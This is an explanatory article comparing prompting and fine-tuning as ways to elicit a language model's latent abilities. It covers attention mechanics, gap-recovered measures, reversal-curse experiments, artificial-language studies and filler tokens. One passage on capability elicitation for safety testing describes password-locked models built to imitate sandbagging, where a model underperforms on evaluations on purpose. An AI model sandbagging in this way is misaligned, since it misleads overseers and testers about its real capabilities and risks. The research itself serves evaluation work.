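# Why prompting sometimes unlocks more of a language model's latent computation than fine-tuning does

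## What does it mean to unlock a computation a model already has?

A large language model is a computer program that estimates which piece of text is likely to come next in a passage. Developers build one by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until its estimates fit a very large body of writing. This process, called pretraining, gives the model many abilities that nobody specified in advance, and how well it shows them depends on how someone asks. For example, a model that fails most of a set of arithmetic problems when asked for only the answers may solve most of them when the request also includes a few worked solutions.

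Elicitation is any technique meant to make a model show an ability it already has. Prompting does this by changing the input text, while fine-tuning changes the model's weights through further training on the task. Fine-tuning is often more effective, but sometimes a prompt draws out more from the same model. This is puzzling at first, since fine-tuning can adjust every weight.

The puzzle matters for safety testing because companies and government institutes test models for dangerous abilities, and a test that fails to bring out an ability will understate the risk. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, argues that a claim about what a model can do is only a claim about one testing configuration unless it comes with an account of how the testers elicited the ability.

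### From text to prediction

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that dates from 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and begins by looking up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. In GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model that made prompting a subject of research, each vector has 12,288 entries. The vectors then pass through the network's layers, 96 in GPT-3, and each layer revises them. The vector at each token's position, as it is updated from layer to layer, is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Each layer reads from the stream and adds a result back, which stays available to the layers after it unless one of them removes it.

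Each layer has two parts. A feed-forward block works on one position at a time, while attention moves information between positions. Attention is therefore the only route by which a prompt can affect the answer to the question that follows it. A layer contains many attention heads running in parallel. For the current position *i*, a head multiplies the position's vector by a learned matrix to get a query, and multiplies the vectors at that position and all earlier ones by two other learned matrices to get a key and a value for each. The query encodes what kind of information is relevant at *i*; the key at position *j* encodes what kind of information is on offer there. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the computation, which in slightly simplified notation is:

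attention(i, j) = softmax over j of (query_i · key_j / √d)

output(i) = sum over j of attention(i, j) × value_j × W_O

Here *d* is the length of the key vectors, W_O is another learned matrix, and softmax turns a list of scores into positive shares that sum to one. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example "A scared, winged creature". A head whose query at "creature" matches the keys of adjectives takes most of its information from "scared" and "winged". The vector at "creature" then carries what the model needs to predict a suitable verb. Heads in different layers can also combine into larger mechanisms, such as induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it.

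After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. One trip through all the layers is called a forward pass. To produce a longer answer, the program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs another pass.

A model's weights, which fill the learned matrices, stay the same from one input to the next, while its activations, which include the residual stream, the queries, keys and values, and the attention shares, change with the input. A prompt placed before a question adds positions, so the sum over *j* gains new terms. Because the shares must sum to one, the new terms also reduce the attention given to the old ones. Every later layer then works on altered vectors, although no matrix has changed. Fine-tuning changes the matrices, so the bare question produces different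 activations. According to *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025), a prompt steers the model's internal state through an update rule that pretraining has fixed, whereas fine-tuning can modify that rule.

### Changing the input

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which introduced GPT-3, classified prompts by the number of solved examples they contain. A zero-shot prompt has only an instruction, such as "Translate English to French", and the item to translate. A one-shot prompt adds one solved example, and a few-shot prompt adds several. For instance, pairs such as "sea otter => loutre de mer" come before "cheese =>", and the model continues the pattern. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at once, which typically left room for 10 to 100 examples.

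In-context learning means adapting to a task from material in the prompt, with the weights unchanged. Brown and colleagues meant the term to be neutral on whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises a pattern from training. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, uses the term in the same broad sense but notes that practitioners often reserve it for cases where the model appears to learn something new.

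A prompt can also change how the model reaches its answer. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt's solved examples include their intermediate steps and the model then writes out its own steps before answering. Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" can have this effect even without examples.

All of these are hard prompts, which consist of ordinary tokens, whereas a soft prompt consists of vectors. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) placed a short series of adjustable vectors before the question's own vectors. They tuned the added vectors by gradient descent, the standard training procedure, which repeatedly adjusts numbers to reduce the error, and kept the model's weights fixed. For their largest model, which has 11 billion weights, a soft prompt of five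 vectors has 20,480 adjustable numbers. A soft prompt is therefore trained, as a fine-tuned model is, but it affects the model only through its input. It can also put the model into internal states that no typed text would produce. If a soft prompt succeeds where every typed prompt has failed, that is some evidence that the weights already held the ability and people had not found the words to elicit it, though the tuned vectors may themselves carry information about the task.

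### Changing the weights

Supervised fine-tuning uses inputs *x* paired with the outputs *y* that the trainer wants. Training adjusts the weights to maximise the sum of log P(y_t | x, y_<t) over every token *t* in every output. Each term is the log of the probability that the model gives to the correct token, given the input and the correct tokens before it. Pretraining uses much the same objective on a far broader body of text. The formula doesn't separate the substance of a demonstration from its wording, so training pushes the model to imitate both.

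Reinforcement learning fine-tuning needs only a way to score attempts, not demonstrations. In the version described in *LoRA Without Regret*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, the model makes several attempts at each problem, the trainer subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score, and gradient descent makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. The method can only reinforce what the model already sometimes produces. Each attempt also provides very little information, roughly one bit by Thinking Machines' count, so a run on 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each supplies about 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, can learn from every token of every demonstration.

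Adjusting all the weights of a large model is expensive, and many experiments use a cheaper substitute. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed low-rank adaptation, which freezes each weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product adds a correction:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With eight columns in B and eight rows in A, training adjusts only 65,536. B starts at zero, so the adapted model is initially identical to the original. Thinking Machines reports that such adapters match full fine-tuning on datasets of the usual size but do worse when the data exceed the adapter's capacity. A disappointing score after fine-tuning may therefore reflect the limits of the adapter rather than those of the model.

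### Measuring what remains hidden

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt gets it to do so, where a reasonable prompt is one that does not itself supply the capability. Latent computation is a corresponding idea about the model's internal processing. It is processing that the model's existing weights can carry out under some input but do not carry out under the plain one.

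Putting a number on it takes a few more definitions. The ceiling is the best performance the model could show on a task under any elicitation within a stated budget. The elicitation gap is the ceiling minus the performance actually measured. Gap recovered is the share of the distance from plain performance to a known ceiling that a method closes:

gap recovered = (method − plain) / (ceiling − plain)

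Suppose a model answers 20% of a set of questions correctly when given only the question, 50% after fine-tuning and 65% with a good prompt, and that the ceiling is 80%. Fine-tuning recovers (50 − 20) / (80 − 20) = 50% of the gap between the question-only score and the ceiling, and the prompt recovers (65 − 20) / (80 − 20) = 75%. The remaining elicitation gap is 30 points after fine-tuning and 15 points after prompting.

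The formula comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), who used it to measure how much of a strong model's ability a weaker model could bring out by supervising it. Their floor was the weak supervisor's score. Their ceiling was the strong model's score after fine-tuning on correct answers, which they said should intuitively correspond to "everything the strong model knows". That ceiling suited their question, but it doesn't work for comparing prompting with fine-tuning, because it assumes that fine-tuning on correct answers brings out all of the model's ability. In the invented example, the ceiling would be 50%, and the prompt would recover 150% of the gap.

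The weak point of this measure is the ceiling, which testers know only when they have built it into the model. Greenblatt and colleagues did this by training models to perform well only when the prompt contains a password, so the score with the password is the ceiling. They were imitating sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability on an evaluation. For an ordinary model the ceiling is an estimate, and usually a low one, because nobody can rule out a better prompt that no one has tried. If the true ceiling in the example were 95%, the shares recovered would fall to 40% for fine-tuning and 60% for the prompt. The ratio is also unreliable when the gap between floor and ceiling is small. If plain performance is 78% and the ceiling is 80%, one point of noise in the score shifts the share recovered by 50 points. When the floor is above the supposed ceiling, the figure is invalid,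 as *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) points out.

### Four senses of unlocking

Changing a model's prompt or weights can raise its score in four ways, only two of which are unlocking in the strict sense. A higher score alone therefore does not show that the model already had the computation.

One is selection, in which the weights already contain the processing that the task needs and the intervention gets it to run. Greenblatt and colleagues give the example of translating single words from French to English. A prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator adds no French vocabulary, so any improvement must come from what the weights already hold. Genewein and colleagues describe selection mathematically, treating a pretrained model as an ideal predictor that spreads probability over all the tasks in its training mixture,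 and a prompt as evidence that shifts probability towards one of them. Fine-tuning can also select, by making the right processing run without any prompt.

A prompt can also supply information the model lacks. If the prompt contains a French–English dictionary, the model may translate perfectly without knowing any French. The prompt has then brought out an ability to look things up, and a tester would be wrong to report latent knowledge of French.

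A model may also be able to perform every operation a problem requires but be unable to finish within one forward pass, because it has a fixed number of layers. An attention head at a given layer can read only what earlier positions had computed by that layer. Writing out an intermediate result gets around this limit, because the result enters the next pass at the first layer, so every layer can use it. These extra steps count as unlocking if the model works out their content itself, whereas a prompt that spells out the method also supplies information.

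The last possibility is that the intervention teaches the model something new. Greenblatt and colleagues exclude very large fine-tuning runs because such runs give a model abilities it did not have before. The weights that then perform the task are no longer the ones being tested.

Real cases mix the four. The English–French pairs in a few-shot prompt mostly select an ability the model already has, because a large model has been trained on plenty of French. Pairs in the same layout with words from an invented language would only supply new information. Fine-tuning is harder to classify, because we can't tell by inspecting the changed weights whether training exposed an old ability or built a new one. The size of the training signal is a weak clue, since a few kilobytes can't hold a French vocabulary, though they could hold a good deal of information about which of many existing skills to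 use.

*From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) draws a simpler boundary, in which prompting searches for behaviour within the model's reachable set and fine-tuning changes that set. This is correct, but the reachable set also includes what the model can do only when the prompt supplies the information it needs, such as a dictionary, so it is larger than the set of latent abilities. Any definition based on prompts is also hard to apply when a fine-tuned model scores higher than the original does with any prompt anyone has tried. Either a better prompt exists that nobody has found, or the training taught the model something, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

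### What a fair comparison holds equal

The most basic requirement for comparing prompting with fine-tuning is that both start from the same model, and for some years published comparisons did not meet it. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) point out in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* that most earlier studies compared prompting very large models, such as GPT-3 with 175 billion weights, with fine-tuning much smaller ones, such as RoBERTa-large with 350 million. Such results reflect the 500-fold difference in size more than the difference between the two methods.

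Both methods should also get the same examples, including those used to choose the prompt. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) objects that in much early work, researchers tried many prompts on a large labelled set, kept the best and reported the result as few-shot. The prompt might contain five examples but have been selected using hundreds, which could have been used for fine-tuning.

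A comparison of prompting and fine-tuning should count search effort separately, because small changes to a prompt can change the results. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) cites findings that formatting alone shifts accuracy by several points and that testing with a single prompt can reverse the ranking of two models. Fine-tuning also has settings to search over, such as the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) and the number of passes over the data. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) recommend comparing each method at its best settings. They attribute part of the disagreement in the literature to studies that stopped fine-tuning after one or a few passes.

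Compute is the hardest thing to equalise when comparing prompting with fine-tuning. Ghosh and colleagues liken fine-tuning to a closed-book exam and in-context learning to an open-book one. Fine-tuning requires extra compute during training, whereas prompting requires it at every question. Fifty examples of 200 tokens each, used as a prompt, add 10,000 tokens to every question, or 10 million over a test of 1,000 questions. Forty passes of fine-tuning over the same examples process 400,000 tokens, with roughly three times the compute per token. Fine-tuning looks much less compute-intensive unless the tester stores the prompt's keys and values and reuses them, in which case the model processes the 10,000 tokens only once. Researchers can defend either way of counting, but they have to report which one they used.

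The conditions at test time matter as much. If the prompted model may write out a chain of thought and the fine-tuned model must answer immediately, the comparison measures the value of extra steps. A fine-tuned model also still receives a prompt, and it may score much lower with a bare question than with a good prompt. Ghosh and colleagues argue that the raw probability a model gives to correct text is not comparable between prompting and fine-tuning, since both the weights and the preceding text differ. They instead test whether the model scores correct strings higher than incorrect ones.

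In the invented example, prompting scored 65% and fine-tuning scored 50%. Those scores could have come from choosing the best of 500 prompts using 1,000 labelled questions, then comparing it with a single training run on 16 examples at default settings. They could also have come from comparing one prompt with one well-tuned run on the same 16 examples. Prompting beats fine-tuning in both cases, but only the second would be evidence that the prompt reached something in the model that training had missed.

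## Does a model generalise better from a prompt than from training on the same data?

A model generalises when it does well on questions that differ from the examples it learned from. To compare generalisation from prompting and fine-tuning, researchers use the same model and data for both, then ask questions that the data do not answer word for word.

In an early comparison, published in 2023, Mosbach and colleagues found that in-context learning and fine-tuning generalised about equally well when both used the same models and the same number of examples. The models had between 125 million and 30 billion weights, and results for both methods varied widely with model size and the number of examples. Many researchers at the time believed that in-context learning coped better with unfamiliar data, and that fine-tuned models picked up spurious correlations, which are patterns that predict the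 right answer in the training examples but not elsewhere. For example, a model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another may learn to answer yes whenever the two share most of their words.

Later experiments have found large gaps in both directions, mostly because they test different things. Prompting tends to do better when the model has to draw an inference from facts in the data, and fine-tuning when the test items follow the same pattern as many training examples.

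### Teaching a model invented facts

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, taught invented facts to Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller models. Pretraining could not have supplied the answers, and the original model scored near chance. To test prompting, the researchers put the training set in the prompt and told the model to use it. To test fine-tuning, they trained the model on the same documents for 200 to 1,000 steps, with 8 or 16 examples per step, and then asked the questions without the documents. They scored each question by comparing the probabilities the model gave to several candidate answers, which did not appear in the prompt. For the largest datasets, they prompted with only a random eighth of the documents used for fine-tuning, because long prompts caused interference and many documents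 repeated the same facts.

The largest gap came from a test of the reversal curse, which Berglund and colleagues described in 2024: a model trained on statements of the form "A is B" often cannot produce A when given B. Their dataset describes fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". For one group of celebrities, the name always comes before the description. For another group, some of the 3,600 training examples begin with the name and others with the description, which shows the model that both orders are possible. The test gives a description from the name-first group and asks which of four names it belongs to. Gemini answered correctly nearly every time with the dataset in its prompt, but almost never after fine-tuning.

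The fine-tuned model scored near zero, although guessing would give 25%. Lampinen and colleagues found that it always gave the highest probability to names that had followed a description in training, whatever description the question contained. Those names belonged to the other group of celebrities and were always wrong. The score therefore reflects both a missing link from description to name and a strong bias towards the wrong names.

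*Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen, 2026) removed most of that bias in a follow-up experiment. It used the later Gemini 2.5 Flash and added 120 training examples that only ask for a name from the dataset, with the answer drawn at random, so the model learned to produce every name. The model also had to write the name instead of choosing from a list. Plain fine-tuning still failed, even with 16 attempts at each question, while putting the dataset in the prompt gave the best results. Too little training doesn't explain the failure either. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026), an open Google model with 4 billion weights was fine-tuned for 100,000 steps, and its scores on reversed questions stayed near zero.

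Failing to reverse a statement is an error only when the reversed statement follows from the original. "All dogs are mammals" does not imply "all mammals are dogs", so a model that swapped the two ends of every sentence would often be wrong. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines the task using a relation and its inverse, such as "is the parent of" and "is the child of".

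Lampinen and colleagues also tested reversals of this stricter kind, using nonsense words. The training set contained 100 comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each repeated with ten different opening phrases. The model then had to choose between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and "glon are more dangerous than femp". Prompting still did better than fine-tuning, but by less than on the celebrity data. The researchers suspected that the nonsense words made the prompt harder for the model to use. A further test supports this: when they replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, accuracy with the dataset in the prompt dropped significantly.

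Another dataset used syllogisms, in which two statements together imply a third. From "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", the model should conclude that all troff are yomp. The test scored six possible statements about each pair of words. Fine-tuning did somewhat better than chance, and prompting did much better. Simple association may explain fine-tuning's partial success, because a model that links troff to glon and glon to yomp will tend to link troff to yomp. This gives the right answer here, but would give a wrong one if only some glon were yomp. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, argue more generally that associating concepts produces both correct generalisation from fine-tuned facts and false statements about them.

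The most realistic dataset was a real-world hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects, with the categories and their properties renamed with nonsense words. The facts were scattered over 2,200 short articles in the style of Wikipedia. For instance, one article might include the fact that gruds (dogs) are abmes (mammals), and another that abmes are rony (warm-blooded), and the model would be tested on whether gruds are rony. The wrong answers were properties of other categories in the dataset, so the model could not pick the right one just because it looked familiar. Overall, prompting did better than fine-tuning, with a modest lead on rephrased versions of the training facts and a larger one on reversals and syllogisms.

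In this dataset, fine-tuning did better than chance even on reversals, probably because other facts pointed to the same answers. If a model has learned that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, it has some reason to associate eagles with birds without reversing anything. The reversal curse is therefore strongest for isolated facts and weaker for facts connected to many others.

Prompting barely helped with held-out categories. For each of these, the training data gave only its parent category, and the test covered everything that followed from that fact. The model had to find one sentence among many, look up the parent's properties and apply them to the new category without writing anything down. Chaudhry and colleagues later trained a model to reason in writing before answering. On questions about what a held-out category is like, it did much better than models fine-tuned without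 reasoning, so the lack of intermediate steps may have been part of the difficulty.

### Why training stores a fact in one direction

With the tokens grouped into phrases, the sum of log-probabilities that supervised fine-tuning maximises for the Daphne Barrington example is:

log P(Daphne Barrington | start)
+ log P(is the director of | Daphne Barrington)
+ log P(A Journey Through Time | Daphne Barrington is the director of)

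Training on this sentence makes the name more likely at the start of a sentence and the film title more likely after the name. The reversed question depends on P(Daphne Barrington | the director of A Journey Through Time is), which is not in the sum because the title never comes before the name.

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model, training on the forward sentence does not improve the reverse one, even though the probabilities of both depend on the same weights. The proof represents the model's associations as a matrix, with forward links in one block and reverse links in another. If the training data contain only forward facts, the best solution fills the forward block and leaves the reverse block at zero. The correct answer to a reversed question then gets the same score as the wrong ones.

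A prompt avoids this problem because the name and the description are both in the context when the model answers. In the original sentence, the name comes before the description, so attention can carry information about the name into the description's vectors. When the description appears again in the question, attention can match it to the earlier occurrence and retrieve that information. The model could also find the name in other ways, but all of them need the original sentence to be in the prompt.

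The model can therefore already reverse a relation. It can apply this ability to a fact in its prompt, but mostly not to the same fact stored in its weights, unless the question resembles the training text. Here, the prompt unlocks the model's existing reasoning by supplying a fact that the model did not know. The experiments show that the way a model gets a piece of information affects how much of its existing reasoning it can apply to that information. They do not show that prompts are better at uncovering hidden knowledge.

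*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) presents the reversal curse as one case of a wider pattern. The title comes from psychology. In some maze experiments, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water they came across, but went straight to them when later put back hungry or thirsty. The rats had learned something that was of no use to them at the time. Language models mostly fail to learn this way from training. A model trained on "Plato taught Aristotle" and on the question of whom Plato taught generally won't learn to answer who taught Aristotle, even if it has learned to answer that type of question about other people. When the researchers added an ideal search system that put the relevant training text back in the prompt, the models generalised better on many such tasks.

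If the missing term in the sum causes the failure, adding that term should remove the failure. Coda-Forno and colleagues tested this by modifying fine-tuning. They showed the model a copy of each sentence with some words blanked out, followed by the complete sentence, and trained it to predict the complete one. When the name was blank, the model had to predict it with the description already in its input, as a reversed question requires. Accuracy on reversed questions rose from near zero to 45.0% on the celebrity data and 16.7% on the nonsense comparisons. When they repeated the training without ever blanking out the name, accuracy was 0% on both datasets.

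They also looked for signs that the model now stored each fact in a single form it could use in both directions, and found few. The model's internal vectors for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a simple linear classifier could not distinguish these pairs from pairs of unrelated facts. The model seems to have learned to store the reverse separately, though the two could still be linked in a nonlinear way that the classifier could not detect.

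### Training on the model's own inferences

Lampinen and colleagues supplied the missing text another way, by having a model write it. In one prompt, they asked the model to rephrase and reverse each training sentence. In the other, they gave it the whole training set along with one target document and asked for every conclusion that followed from the two together. They then fine-tuned on the original data plus these inferences.

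Fine-tuning on the expanded set did about as well as prompting on the celebrity data, and better than prompting on the nonsense reversals, the syllogisms and many parts of the category hierarchy. It even improved accuracy on rephrased versions of facts that were already in the training set.

This result rules out some explanations of the original gap. The weights can evidently store the reversed facts, and a fine-tuned model can retrieve them without help from the prompt. A model had also derived all of the expanded data from the original documents, so the data contained no outside information. Fine-tuning had failed because the original text did not train the model to predict the right words.

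When the expanded training documents contained several versions of a fact, splitting them into single sentences improved fine-tuning, which fits the same account. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that a model learns little from a sentence that earlier text in the same document makes easy to predict, because the error is small and the weights hardly change. On this view, splitting up the document removes that earlier text, so the model has to store the fact in its weights. Without the added inferences, splitting sometimes made results worse.

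However, adding inferences to the training data does not teach a model to draw inferences from its weights in general. Chaudhry and colleagues built two separate hierarchies, each with 350 invented categories described in 7,140 documents. They fine-tuned a model on both but added inferences for only one. The model improved on that hierarchy, but on the other it did no better than after plain fine-tuning. The researchers think some of the improvement came from added sentences that matched the test questions exactly.

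The technique is therefore best understood as doing in-context reasoning in advance and saving the results in the weights. It works if the trainer can predict the kinds of question that will come up. For example, the prompt used to generate reversals included reversals among its sample answers. When the original documents are in the prompt, nobody has to predict the questions, because the model can draw whatever inference a question requires.

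Chaudhry and colleagues got further by training the model, partly with reinforcement learning, to recall relevant facts in writing before answering. This carried over to the second hierarchy, and in the first it did about as well as prompting on syllogisms. Isolated reversals remained hard. In one successful case, the model went through the celebrities one at a time, recalled each description and checked it against the question. This method avoids the missing link by using only the forward direction, but it often failed because the model had to produce the right name first and its checks were unreliable.

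### Learning a procedure instead of a fact

Many of the abilities that evaluators care about are procedures, such as solving a type of problem, and the reversal curse has no obvious counterpart there. Lampinen and colleagues included a preliminary test of this kind in an appendix. They invented an operation called the derivatoid, which looks like a derivative from calculus but follows different rules. An exponential b^x becomes x^b, for example, and sin(x) becomes meep(x). The derivatoid of a product is the two factors in reverse order, plus the product of their derivatoids:

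35^x × sin(x) → sin(x) × 35^x + x^35 × meep(x)

The model received only worked examples and had to infer the rules from them. The examples included each type of function but left out some combinations, such as exponentials multiplied by logarithms.

With few examples, prompting did better than fine-tuning, but adding more examples to the prompt made little difference, while fine-tuning improved steadily. Both methods were about as accurate on the new combinations as on the familiar ones. The model therefore learned more from a few examples when prompted, but was no better at extending the rules to new cases. In the celebrity results, by contrast, the fine-tuned model had learned the facts but could not use them in reverse. The derivatoid results are also less certain. Fine-tuning was expensive, so each of its data points rests on only three training sets, compared with 3,000 samples for prompting.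 The score measured overlap with the correct output, so a partly wrong answer could still score well.

The researchers also tried to improve fine-tuning on eight examples by adding a short comment before each answer, such as a note that the expression was an exponential multiplied by a trigonometric function. This helped, but placing the same comment after the answer did not. The comment probably worked as an intermediate step when the model answered, since the procedure begins by identifying the type of function. If it had only helped the model store the rule, its position might have mattered less. Comments written by a language model gave no improvement, though the researchers had not refined the prompt that produced them.

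### Learning an artificial language

Ghosh and colleagues tested pattern learning on a much larger scale, with 18 open models from six families and between 1 and 1,024 examples. The task was to learn an artificial language from sample strings, with no instructions. In one of the languages, the smallest units are short runs of digits, and each unit has two equally likely forms:

P → 3 1, or 1 2 3
Q → 6 5, or 6 4 5
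R → 9 8 7, or 8 7

Higher-level rules arrange these units into groups, such as Q P R, and the groups into longer strings. Producing a typical string takes 23 choices between two options, so any such string has a probability of about one in 8.4 million. Memorising the examples would therefore help little.

To measure learning, the researchers slightly altered valid strings and checked whether the model assigned the originals a higher probability than the altered versions. The strictest version of the test changes a single digit. For example, Q P R can produce 6 5 3 1 8 7, but changing the last digit gives 6 5 3 1 8 8, which breaks the rules because 8 is always followed by 7.

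The score is the chance that a randomly chosen valid string gets a lower loss than a randomly chosen altered one, where loss is the average negative log-probability per token. Suppose a model gives two valid strings losses of 0.9 and 1.1, and two altered strings losses of 1.0 and 1.4. The valid string has the lower loss in three of the four possible valid-altered pairs, so the score is 0.75. A model that could not tell valid strings from altered ones would score about 0.5, and a perfect one would score 1.

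This test shows why loss alone can be misleading. If fine-tuning lowered all four losses by 0.3, the model would seem to have learned a lot, but the score would still be 0.75. It might only have learned to expect digits. Ghosh and colleagues similarly found that the loss on slightly altered strings fell along with the loss on valid ones.

On new strings from the same language, fine-tuning usually won, and its lead grew with the number of examples. All 18 models eventually scored above 0.99 after fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512. In-context learning came close in only a few models, including Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B. Its results differed far more from one family to another:

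| Model family | In-context learning, up to 32 examples | Fine-tuning, average over 1 to 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Mistral | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Llama-2 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| Gemma | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| OPT | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Pythia | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3 | 0.59 | 0.88 |

Some models could not fit more than 32 strings in a prompt, so the two columns cover different numbers of examples. This makes the table a better guide to differences between model families than to the gap between prompting and fine-tuning. Newer and larger models were not always better at in-context learning. Llama-2-7B did better than Llama-3.1-8B, and the 7-billion-weight Mistral did better than the 12-billion one. Fine-tuning brought the Llama-3 models close to a perfect score, but someone who tested them only with prompts might conclude that they had little ability to learn the language.

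The researchers then tested the same models on related languages, made by changing one to five of the original rules. The first change, for example, replaced 1 2 3 with 1 3 2. The two methods performed about equally on these languages, and both did well only on the one with a single change.

This tie does not contradict the results on invented facts, because the two experiments use different kinds of unfamiliar question. The test on reversed facts measures whether a model can use what it has learned, since anyone who knows that Daphne Barrington directed a film can work out who directed it. The test on altered languages measures how far a learned pattern happens to extend. Nothing in the original strings indicates that 1 3 2 has become valid, and a model that had learned the original language perfectly ought to reject it.

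In-context learning was also more sensitive to vocabulary than fine-tuning. Ghosh and colleagues kept the grammar the same but replaced the digits with letters or with tokens that had hardly appeared in pretraining. Fine-tuning worked well with all three, while in-context learning did worst with the rare tokens. Accuracy also fell when Lampinen and colleagues gave the celebrities nonsense names. In both cases the prompt contained everything the model needed, but the model made less use of it when the symbols were unfamiliar. This is probably because in-context learning depends on the vectors that pretraining assigned to each token, whereas fine-tuning can adjust how the model processes them.

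The two methods also seem to learn in increasingly different ways. With few examples, strings that were difficult for a fine-tuned model tended to be difficult for a prompted one too, but this correlation weakened as both improved. *Comparing the learning dynamics of in-context learning and fine-tuning in language models* reports that in-context learning preserves rich internal representations of the input, which may be one difference between the methods.

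### Why earlier comparisons disagreed

Before these studies, published comparisons had favoured each method about equally often. Ghosh and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to unequal models, unequal data and fine-tuning runs that stopped too early. In their own experiments, fine-tuning typically worked best after about 7 passes over the data for Llama-2, 12 for OPT and 37 for Llama-3, so stopping after one pass would have put it at a serious disadvantage.

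In other studies, prompting did better because the tests depended on general language skills that the model partly lost during fine-tuning. This loss is a drawback of fine-tuning, but a test affected by it measures more than how well the model learned the new task.

Ghosh and colleagues also criticise the 2023 comparison by Mosbach and colleagues for using scores that they think can't be compared between prompting and fine-tuning. The objection is strong for loss, as the digit example shows. It is weaker for accuracy on questions with a fixed set of answers, because choosing one answer already involves comparing it with the others.

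Their concern about the data is more persuasive. They repeated part of the comparison on MNLI, a public dataset from 2018 in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Fine-tuning beat prompting on both familiar and unfamiliar genres of text, without the tie they had found on artificial languages. But changing the genre may not change the task much. One model, Qwen-2.5-7B, also did suspiciously well with both methods, which suggests that it had seen the dataset during pretraining. If so, the test could not show whether the model had learned from the examples or recalled the answers.

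### When each method has the advantage

The answer depends mostly on how closely the training text resembles the test questions. A tester who wants to know what a model can work out from a technical manual should put the manual in the prompt, because fine-tuning on it would mainly prepare the model for questions that follow the manual's wording. If the tester instead has a thousand solved problems of exactly the type tested, fine-tuning is likely to do better, since each solution trains the model on the kind of output the test requires.

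Which method generalises better can depend on the number of examples, even on the same task. Prompting often does better with a handful, as it did on derivatoids. With hundreds, fine-tuning can keep improving after prompting has levelled off or the context window is full. Repeating examples in a prompt does not make up for a shortage of new ones. Fine-tuning normally benefits from several passes over the same data, but Ghosh and colleagues found that repeating strings in a prompt made in-context learning worse.

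The result also depends on the model. When Lampinen and colleagues repeated their category test on Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, a smaller version of the same model, plain fine-tuning beat prompting on some questions, including syllogisms. Models differ in how well they reason in context, and a model that does this poorly will get less out of a prompt, however much information the prompt contains. The evidence on larger models is incomplete. The artificial-language experiments used only models without instruction training, the largest of which had 13 billion weights, and the experiments on invented facts used mainly Google's models. The failure on isolated reversals is better established, because it appeared in two generations of Gemini and in a much smaller open model.

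## Can a prompt give a model more room to compute?

In the comparisons so far, the prompt supplied information, such as facts, examples or rules. A prompt can also raise a model's score without adding information, because every extra token gives the model another position at which to compute. In some recent models, putting a row of dots between a question and its answer improves accuracy, and so does repeating the question. Letting the model write out its own steps helps far more. Fine-tuning doesn't change the number of layers, and it adds positions only if it teaches the model to write more before it answers.

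### The depth of a forward pass

If x(i, ℓ) is the vector at position *i* after layer ℓ, and F_ℓ stands for everything that layer ℓ does, then:

x(i, ℓ) = F_ℓ( x(1, ℓ−1), x(2, ℓ−1), …, x(i, ℓ−1) )

Each vector depends only on the layer below, so a calculation in which each step needs the previous result has to finish by the last layer. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so it does 96 rounds of processing in sequence before it produces a token, whether the prompt contains ten tokens or two thousand.

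Filler tokens are tokens with no task content, placed between a question and its answer. Adding 100 of them makes GPT-3 compute 9,600 more vectors (one per token in each of its 96 layers), and the answer position can draw on these through attention. All of this extra work is parallel, however. The model could look up one fact at the third filler token and another at the tenth, but it can't feed a result from the top layer at one filler token into the bottom layer at the next.

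A prompt that gets a model to write out its steps gives it more room to compute, because each token it writes goes back in at the first layer. In a model with 96 layers, writing a hundred tokens allows a sequence of about 9,600 layers. But each token carries little information, at most about 16 bits with a vocabulary of 50,000, so the model has to put its intermediate results into words.

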